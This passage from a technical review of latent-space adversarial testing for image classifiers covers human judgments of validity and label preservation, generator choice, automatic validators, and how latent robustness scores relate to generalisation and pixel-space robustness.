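Participants judged only whether an image looked modified. The instructions counted filters, recoloured areas and greyscale as modifications, so a plausible image, such as a greyscale photograph straight from a camera, could still count as modified. Nobody asked participants what the images showed, so an ACA image could have looked real but shown something different from the original.

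The attacks may have needed larger changes than usual because the classifier was adversarially trained, which makes it resist small perturbations, and because Fazlija and colleagues chose photographs that it classified correctly with high confidence. They acknowledge that the colour changes were more obvious than in the attacks' original papers, possibly for this reason.

To check whether the results depend on which network is attacked, they tested the finished images on four ordinary networks. How realistic an image looked barely correlated with how many of these networks it fooled. They take this as evidence that the results are not specific to the ResNet-50. But the attacks had already made whatever changes were needed to fool the ResNet-50, so the comparison cannot show how realistic the images would have been if the attacks had needed to fool only an ordinary network.

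The study was also a strict test of realism in other ways:

- Its advertised title was a question about how good people are at detecting modified images, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers.
- Between 14 and 28 people per experiment failed the check with six pairs, which left raters who were better than average at spotting edits.
- Each participant saw 50 images from the same attack and could learn its typical faults.
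- Fazlija and colleagues had removed photographs with watermarks, filters or coloured borders, so the real images were cleaner than ImageNet as a whole.
- DiffAttack and AdvPP generated images of 224 × 224 and 256 × 256 pixels, while the real photographs kept their original dimensions, so size or sharpness may have given some altered images away.

People who are not looking for edits might accept many of these images as real. The ratings could therefore underestimate how often an attacker would succeed when the input only has to look real at a glance.

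Some individual images can also be convincing even when the average rating is low. AdvPP succeeded on 241 photographs, and each received about ten ratings. An average of −0.52 could come from a mix of obviously altered images and some that most people took for real. An evaluator with ratings for each image can discard the obviously altered ones. In the study, none of these attacks reliably produced realistic images, so an evaluator needs to make that check.

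### Valid images that have changed class

Riccio and Tonella compared five tools for testing ordinary classifiers by asking people what the generated images show. DeepXplore changes pixels directly by adding patches or changing the brightness, and DLFuzz does so by adding faint noise. Sinvad changes a latent code, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of a GAN's early layers. DeepJanus turns a digit into a vector drawing and moves its control points.

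Each tool made 100 misclassified images from MNIST fives and 100 from photographed house numbers showing a 5. Every tool except DeepJanus also made 20 from ImageNet photographs of pizza. Two people labelled each image, and 220 people took part in total. The table leaves out images on which the two disagreed. "Label kept" is the share of valid images that still belonged to the original class.

| Tool | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | Pizza: valid | Pizza: label kept |
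|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

On digits, nearly all the images from the two generative tools were valid, but little more than half of those were still fives. Faint pixel noise almost never changed the digit that people saw. The main drawback of searching in latent space is that a generator can turn a 5 into a clean picture of a 6, and a test that keeps the original label then counts a correct answer as an error.

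The effect can be large, as it was for Sinvad's house numbers. The two assessors agreed on 74 of the 100 images. They considered 67 of these valid, but only about six of the 67 still showed a 5. Some of the loss may be because the photographs themselves are small and blurred. Only half of the valid house numbers kept their original label after DLFuzz added noise, too, and without assessors' labels for the unaltered photographs, it is hard to say how many of those photographs people would have misread anyway. The pizza results are less certain because they rest on at most 20 images per tool, and on only 10 for Sinvad after the disagreements are removed.

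Maryam and colleagues ran the same search with three kinds of generator: VAEs, GANs and a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. They tested ordinary classifiers on five tasks: digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. For each task, every generator produced 100 starting images, and the search used only those that the classifier labelled correctly. It kept 25 latent codes at a time, added random noise to the most promising ones and combined them, for up to 250 rounds or until an image was misclassified. Each number in a code had to stay within the range observed for that generator, but the code could move any distance from its starting point within those ranges.

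Two people labelled each misclassified image, with 364 assessors in total. The table gives the results for the larger of two initial step sizes. Here an image counts as valid only if both assessors considered it valid, and images they disagreed on remain in the total, so these percentages are not comparable with those of Riccio and Tonella. The last column gives the share of all misclassified images that were valid and had kept their label.

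| Task | Generator | Misclassified images | Valid | Valid images that kept their label | Valid with label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | VAE | 99 | 74% | 49% | 36% |
| Digits | GAN | 96 | 70% | 63% | 44% |
| Digits | Diffusion | 87 | 40% | 34% | 14% |
| House numbers | VAE | 66 | 39% | 31% | 12% |
| House numbers | GAN | 83 | 36% | 50% | 18% |
| House numbers | Diffusion | 95 | 23% | 18% | 4% |
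| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 31% | 33% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 32% | 23% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 62% | 69% | 43% |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 100% | 64% | 64% |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 84% | 32% | 27% |
| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 94% | 56% | 53% |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Pizza | GAN | 99 | 87% | 51% | 44% |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 100% | 86% | 86% |

People confirmed 363 of the 1,104 misclassified images (33%) as valid images with their original label. Without this human check, the test would have reported about three times as many classifier errors as people confirmed. With an initial step a tenth as large, people confirmed 271 of 715 (38%). Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps make images less likely to be valid or to keep their original label.

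The best generator depends on the task. Stable Diffusion did much better than the other two on CIFAR-10 but did worst on digits and house numbers. Maryam and colleagues suggest that diffusion does not suit such small, simple images. The VAEs' high percentages on ImageNet are based on very few images, because the classifier recognised only 14 of their 100 starting teddy bears and 25 of their pizzas. Assessors of ImageNet images could also answer that they saw "another real-world object", so validity may be higher on those tasks partly because the question was easier.

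Specifying a class for the generator did not guarantee an image of that class. The GANs received the intended class as an input and Stable Diffusion received a text description of it, but nearly half of the valid images Stable Diffusion generated for the teddy-bear class no longer showed a teddy bear. Maryam and colleagues used weaker text guidance during the search than for the starting images. Weaker guidance makes the image follow the description less closely, which may explain some of these changes.

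### Truncating the latent code

Truncation gives up some variety in exchange for cleaner images. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured its effect with StyleGAN2, a GAN that first converts the random code into an intermediate code w. Truncation pulls w towards the average intermediate code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Truncation at ψ = 1 leaves images unchanged, and lower values bring every image closer to an average one. The search gradually mixed each truncated code with the code of another class until the classifier's answer changed. For each setting, it collected 25 images that remained similar to their starting images. Two assessors then decided whether each was a valid example of the original class, so a single question covered both validity and label. Merabishvili and colleagues measured diversity as the average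 perceptual distance between pairs of accepted images.

| Data set | Valid at ψ = 1 | Valid at ψ = 0.6 | Valid at ψ = 0.5 | Diversity at ψ = 1 | Diversity at ψ = 0.6 | Diversity at ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 44% | 80% | 68% | 0.194 | 0.152 | 0.143 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 96% | 100% | 0.240 | 0.166 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52% | 68% | 64% | 0.424 | 0.383 | 0.338 |

On MNIST, truncation to ψ = 0.6 raised the number of accepted images from 11 to 20 out of 25 and reduced diversity by about a fifth. The increase is hard to attribute to chance. The drop to 17 at ψ = 0.5 could well be due to chance, as could the whole difference on CIFAR-10. At the best MNIST setting, one image in five was still not a valid example of its class.

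The search produced more accepted failures with truncation. Per 100 starting codes, the number rose from 2.2 to 4.4 on MNIST at ψ = 0.6, and from 4.7 to 13.5 on CIFAR-10 at ψ = 0.5. But the diversity measure covers only the accepted images, so it cannot be used to identify the unusual but genuine inputs that the truncated generator no longer makes.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ separately for each starting code, only as far as necessary. On MNIST, the assessors accepted 60% of the resulting images, and diversity was 0.252, higher than without truncation. On CIFAR-10, they accepted no more images than without truncation. If the MNIST result holds for larger samples, an evaluator could gain some validity without losing diversity.

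### Automatic checks in place of people

Human labels cost money and take time, so evaluators would like to reject bad images automatically. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators that do this, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a VAE trained on the classifier's training data and accept an image if the VAE reproduces it well enough. SelfOracle sets its threshold to reject a chosen share of ordinary images, here 0.01%. DAIV chooses the threshold that best separates ordinary images from an unrelated data set.

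On average, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, but they made some systematic errors. DeepXplore's altered digits often have backgrounds that are not fully black. People considered 75 of them valid and 18 invalid. DAIV rejected 65 of the valid ones and accepted all 18 invalid ones, and SelfOracle did almost the same. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including four of Sinvad's that people rejected as showing no real object. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on such a varied dataset can reconstruct almost any image from familiar small details, even if the whole image makes no sense.

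Some of the disagreement arises because the validators measure resemblance to the training data, which is closer to plausibility than to validity. People can read a digit on a grey background, but MNIST contains nothing like it. The same applies to DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers. People agreed with each other on 76 of these images and recognised 46 of them, while the validators rejected all but one of the 76. An evaluator who wants only plausible inputs might be right to reject these images. But the validators also accepted the meaningless ImageNet pictures, and neither validator checks whether an image has kept its label.

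Fazlija and colleagues compared people's ratings with standard image-quality metrics. In a combined ranking on eight metrics, NCF came first, although people had found its images the most visibly altered. AdvPP and ACA came last. On one of the metrics, a Fréchet distance calculated like FID but with a newer network, NCF scored 147 and AdvPP scored 1,865 (lower is better).

This comparison is not a fair test of the Fréchet distance, because the distance tends to be larger for small samples. NCF's score is based on about 2,700 images and AdvPP's on 241. Across the six attacks, the distance rises as the number of images falls, with one exception. The result is still a reason to be cautious about FID, which Yüksel and colleagues and Shaar and colleagues used to judge latent-space attacks. FID scores are hard to interpret unless the sets have the same size, and they do not measure what people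 would notice.

Metrics that score one image at a time avoid the problem of sample size, but they did little better at matching human ratings. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 metrics that compare an altered image with its original. TOPIQ, the best overall, had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, 0.10 for AdvPP and slightly below zero for cAdv. These metrics measure how much an image has changed, whereas the participants judged it without seeing the original, so a large but natural-looking change lowers the metric's score without lowering the human rating.

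GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can examine images, did better on some attacks. It received almost the same instructions as the participants and rated one image at a time. Checking a full set of 2,966 images cost about $4.90, compared with $293 for a human study. GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 96% of the real photographs and negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks. But it gave negative ratings to only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's. Its average rating for AdvPP's images was +0.50, compared with −0.52 from people.

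GPT-4o was thus more useful for comparing attacks than for checking individual images. Its ratings, like the participants', ranked AdvPP as the least visible attack and ACA as the second least, but as a filter it would have let through most of AdvPP's images. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to what models in late 2026 can detect. An evaluator would need to compare any newer model with human ratings in the same way before relying on it.

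Some recent work on test generation uses an automatic measure without any human check. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, which encodes an image and moves its code 30% of the way towards the code of an image from another class. It then replaces each part of the code with the nearest entry in a learned list and decodes the result. On ImageNet, more than 60% of the images made this way changed the classifier's answer.

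To check that LATTE's images stay close to their originals, Duan and colleagues compared the features that DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, extracts from each image and its original. The average distance was 0.112 on MNIST and 0.066 on ImageNet, lower than for Sinvad and another latent-space method. LATTE's images therefore changed less by this measure, but they may not have kept their labels. Tramèr and colleagues' proof applies here too, since a distance that always separated the classes would already solve the classification task.

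LATTE also compares the classifier's prediction on the generated image with its prediction on the original photograph, so a prediction that changes only because the image was encoded and decoded counts as a failure. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that a changed prediction is not necessarily a mistake and treat it as a sign of instability. Having people label only 100 randomly chosen failures would be enough to estimate the share of real mistakes to within about ten percentage points.

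## What a latent-space robustness score measures

A latent-space robustness score is the share of correctly classified test images for which a search of the latent ball finds no error. Stutz and colleagues argue that this kind of robustness is essentially generalisation, a classifier's ability to correctly classify new inputs from the data distribution. They regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary mistakes that a large enough test set would also contain, because these examples could have come from that distribution. If they are right, more training data should protect a classifier against latent attacks but do little against pixel-space attacks, which mostly leave the manifold.

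### Attack success and test error

To test this, they trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training-set size. On FONTS and EMNIST, the latent attack's success rate was closely related to test error and fell with it. The relationship was weaker for images of clothing. They think this is because the VAE-GANs' images were not close enough to the classifier's real errors. The pixel-space attack's success rate barely changed with test error, except in networks with adversarial training. Both results held for other architectures and for attacks with an l_2 limit.

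The flat pixel-space result may partly be a ceiling effect. Against fully connected networks, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time at every level of test error, so a modest gain in robustness could not have shown up. For photographs of faces, however, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average perturbation size, which led to the same conclusion as the success rate.

They use these results to dispute Tsipras and colleagues' argument that accuracy and pixel-space robustness must conflict. That argument depends on an artificial task in which the attacker may move an input until it is more typical of the other class, so even a perfect classifier would appear to fail. In the experiments, extra data improved accuracy without reducing robustness, although different training methods could still improve one while reducing the other.

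If on-manifold errors are generalisation errors, training on them should improve accuracy on ordinary test images. It did so by a large margin on FONTS, especially with few training images, and a VAE-GAN worked about as well as the true program. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and largely disappeared for clothing and faces, which are harder to model. Stutz and colleagues then replaced the generator with shifts, shears, rotations and changes of scale chosen to cause errors. This restored the gain on EMNIST and clothing, which suggests the quality of the generators had limited it.

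Yüksel and colleagues found a similar pattern with only 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Ordinary training with the usual flips and rotations reached 64.1% accuracy, training on the flow's adversarial images reached 80.4%, and training on images from VAE-GANs reached only 58.9%. Training on images made by randomly changing the flow's codes reached 70.1%, so the search for errors accounts for only part of the gain. The generator may also pass on information from images the classifier was not given. Yüksel and colleagues say that in Stutz and colleagues' design, the generator learns from the full data set even when the classifier receives only part of it.

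### Worst cases and averages

The claim that on-manifold robustness is generalisation holds only if the altered image is plausible and keeps its label, and an imperfect generator guarantees neither condition. Even when both hold, an on-manifold adversarial example proves only that the test error is above zero. A network's output changes continuously, so it normally also misclassifies inputs very close to the example, but these may add only a tiny amount to the test error.

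Suppose codes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. If the errors form a single interval of length 0.01, an attack that can move a code by up to 0.005 succeeds on about 1% of the correctly classified codes. If they form 100 evenly spaced intervals of length 0.0001, the same attack succeeds on all of them. The network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on concentric spheres was an extreme case. Random testing found no errors on the spheres, but an attack found some.

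The theory of Vilucchio and colleagues shows how the gap grows with dimension for linear classifiers. Their inputs have d independent Gaussian coordinates and an average squared length of 1. Let m be the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. The share of inputs whose answer an attacker can flip with an l_2 change of at most ε, while leaving the true score w\*·x unchanged, is

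2Φ(ε√(d(1 − m²))) − 1

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. At m = 0.99, the classifier's ordinary error rate is 4.5% in any number of dimensions. With ε = 0.1, however, the attacker can flip 11% of the answers when d is 100, 57% when d is 3,072 and 84% when d is 10,000.

More training data brings the learned weights closer to the true ones. In the theory, errors under label-preserving attacks therefore fall as data increase, as Stutz and colleagues observed for latent attacks. Unlike in the experiments, the standard robust error also falls, though more slowly, probably because the theory's Gaussian data fill every direction, so no attack can leave the manifold.

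Stutz and colleagues drew their conclusion from networks that differed mainly in how much data they were trained on, and the errors may have been arranged similarly in all of them. If errors lie beyond a flat boundary in a Gaussian latent space, for example, reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% also reduces the share of codes within a distance of 1 of an error, from 9.2% to 1.8%. Changing the training method can alter this relationship between the two rates.

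Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, compared training methods on images that lie exactly on a generator's manifold. They trained StyleGAN on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, searched for the latent code that best reproduced each photograph, and replaced the photograph with the image generated from that code. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks trained on these images. The pixel-space attack had an l_∞ limit of 4/255, and the latent attack could change each number in the code by up to 0.02. None of the networks was trained on the fog attack, which adds simulated fog chosen to cause errors.

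| Training | Unaltered images | Pixel-space attack | Latent attack | Fog attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.03% |
| On pixel-space attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% | 19.76% |
| On one-step latent attacks | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% | 11.12% |
| On five-step latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% | 22.39% |
| On pixel-space and latent attacks | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 31.78% |

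A latent robustness score clearly depends on more than ordinary accuracy. The ordinary network was right about three-quarters of the unaltered images but almost none of the images under the latent attack. The networks also rank differently on the two measures. Training on one-step latent attacks gave the highest accuracy, but training on five-step attacks gave more latent robustness. Pixel-space training slightly lowered accuracy but improved latent robustness. One generator covers all ten classes, so some of the latent attack's successes may be images whose class changed, and Lin and colleagues report no human labels to check this.

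### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

A network trained on five-step latent attacks had 0.25% accuracy against pixel-space attacks, and one trained on pixel-space attacks had 7.23% accuracy against latent ones. Lin and colleagues attribute the 0.25% figure to the lack of off-manifold images in latent training. Training on both kinds of attack kept nearly all of the pixel-space robustness and about three-quarters of the latent robustness, and gave the best result against fog.

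In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yüksel and colleagues, adversarial training in pixel space reduced robustness to latent-space attacks. Under the flow-based latent attack, a PGD-trained network had 36.2% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The PGD-trained network was less accurate before the attack, at about 85%, but it also lost a larger share of its accuracy, 57% compared with 38%.

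In *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) found that the effect of pixel-space training depends on which features an attack changes. They generated ImageNet images with BigGAN, a GAN that takes the class as an input, and altered the intermediate values in its layers until a classifier returned a randomly chosen wrong label. Early layers control properties such as shape, and late layers control fine detail such as texture. Someone who did not know the study's purpose checked the labels, and the researchers left out images whose class had changed. The table gives the average size of the change that caused the error, scaled by how much each value normally varies. Figures are comparable only within a column.

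| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50 trained on l_2 attacks | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50 trained on l_∞ attacks | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet-B4, no adversarial training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

Dunn and colleagues call pixel-space adversarial training counterproductive, but their figures support this only for attacks limited to the first six layers. There, the adversarially trained networks failed after changes about a third as large as those needed to make the ordinary ResNet-50 fail. When the attack could use every layer, they withstood changes more than eight times as large as the ordinary ResNet-50 did. Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks depend mainly on texture, while adversarially trained ones ignore fine detail and depend on larger features, some of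 which are also unreliable.

The averages may understate the robustness of the more robust networks, because large changes are the most likely to alter an image's class and therefore be excluded from the results. EfficientNet-B4 did about as well as the adversarially trained networks when the attack could use every layer, and it is much more accurate on ImageNet (85%, compared with 55% to 58%). This is consistent with a link between latent robustness and generalisation, but it is only one network, and its architecture and training method differ from those of the others.

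Pixel-space training helped against the latent attack of Lin and colleagues but did harm against that of Yüksel and colleagues. The results for different layers might also explain this difference, because the two generators' codes may control features of different sizes, but neither experiment separates coarse changes from fine ones.

Robust classifiers still need adversarial training in pixel space, even though models of the data have improved. In the leading method for CIFAR-10, a classifier trains on images from a diffusion model, but PGD still perturbs those images during training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) used up to 50 million such images in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. They also trained a linear classifier on a diffusion model's internal representation of each image. This classifier resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network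 but was not competitive without adversarial training.

### Gaps in coverage

A latent search also misses real inputs that the generator cannot produce. When Lin and colleagues tested their ordinary network on the original photographs instead of the generator's versions of them, its accuracy fell from 74.72% to 67.21%, or about 540 more errors on 7,200 test images. They had trained the network only on the generator's versions, which probably made the drop larger. But a latent search would have found none of these errors, because it tests the classifier only on generated images.

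Generators can also produce some kinds of image too rarely. Maryam and colleagues mention mode collapse, in which a GAN learns only some of the features in its training images and its outputs become less varied. Suppose 1% of real images are of an unusual kind, and a classifier fails on half of these and on 1% of the rest. Its true error rate is 1.49%. If the generator makes the unusual kind only 0.1% of the time, the error rate on random codes is 1.05%, about 30% below the true rate.

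Starting the search from real test images may not solve this, because the generator may turn an unusual photograph into a more typical one. Even when the reconstructions are accurate, an average over all test images gives a rare class little weight. An evaluator can reduce both problems by reporting each class's score separately, along with the share of its real images that the generator reproduces recognisably.

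The score excludes off-manifold attacks by design. This is a serious omission when an attacker can submit any pixels, as the networks trained only on latent attacks show. The risk is lower if the attacker has no access to the network, since Shaar and colleagues note that pixel-space attacks often transfer poorly between architectures, particularly from convolutional networks to vision transformers.

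A classifier can get a better latent score because it has become more vulnerable off the manifold. Vilucchio and colleagues also study a linear classifier whose input features come from a latent code plus random noise. If there are more features than numbers in the code, some directions in feature space contain only noise. Putting more weight on those directions makes the classifier's output vary more. Changing the code cannot affect that part of the output, so a latent attack of a given size succeeds less often. By the same formulas, an attack on the features succeeds more often.

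### How the generator changes the score

The same classifier can get different scores with two perfect generators. Suppose one generator, G₁, takes codes of two numbers with a Gaussian prior. A second generator, G₂, rotates each code about the origin by an angle in radians equal to the code's length, then applies G₁. Rotation does not change a code's length, and the prior is the same in every direction, so both generators produce the same images equally often.

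However, codes at different distances from the origin rotate by different angles, which distorts the latent ball. Around a code of length 2, a small step in G₂'s latent space can be up to 2.4 times longer or shorter than the corresponding step in G₁'s. If the nearest error is 0.1 away under G₁, it may be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.24 away under G₂. Comparing the generators' images would not help an evaluator choose between these distances.

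Real generators also differ in the images they produce and in where a search starts. Maryam and colleagues started from encoded test images for the VAEs but from random codes for the GANs and the diffusion model. On the teddy-bear task, the search caused an error on every VAE starting image that the classifier recognised. The VAE still produced only 14 failures, compared with the GAN's 85, which makes the classifier look far more robust when tested with the VAE.

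A latent score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how they obtained it:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The generator, its training data and whether each class has its own | These determine which images the search can reach |
| Reconstruction accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after encoding and decoding | It shows how many images the search could test and how many errors existed before it began |
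| The norm and radius, with the typical change in the image | The same radius can mean different things in different latent spaces |
| Any likelihood limit, with the share of real test images that meet it | It shows how much of the real data the search covers |
| The number of search steps and restarts | A weaker search makes a classifier look more robust |
| The share of failures that people consider valid and label-preserving | It separates the classifier's errors from the generator's |

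### Correcting a failure rate

Human labels make it possible to correct the raw failure rate. If a search causes F errors on T test images, people consider a share v of the altered images valid, and a share k of the valid ones have kept their label, then

confirmed failure rate = (F / T) · v · k

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 test images correctly and still labels 940 correctly after reconstruction. The search finds an error for 400 of the 940, a raw failure rate of 42.6%. People label a random 100 of these failures and consider 80 valid. Of those 80, 50 still belong to the original class, so v is 0.8 and k is 0.625. The confirmed failure rate is therefore 21.3%, though with a sample of only 100, the true figure could be from roughly 17% to 26%. The evaluator should report the 60 images lost in reconstruction separately, because the search never tested them.

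The confirmed rate is a lower estimate, because the search stopped at the first error and the latent balls behind the 200 or so rejected images may still contain real errors. If people label all 400 failures and reject exactly 200, and further searching finds a confirmed error for 80 of the rejected images, the rate rises to 280 out of 940, or 29.8%, with 120 images still undecided. If all 120 turned out to be real failures, the rate would return to 42.6%. It could be higher if the search missed errors near the remaining 540 images.

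Each classifier needs its own correction. Riccio and Tonella cite an earlier study of theirs in which the failures found for a high-quality classifier were more likely to be invalid than those found for a poor one. Suppose a second classifier has a raw failure rate of 30%, and people confirm 80% of its failures. It looks more robust than the first classifier, whose raw rate is 42.6%, but its confirmed rate is 24%, compared with 21.3% for the first. An evaluator who used the human labels for one classifier's failures to correct both rates would rank the classifiers in the wrong order.
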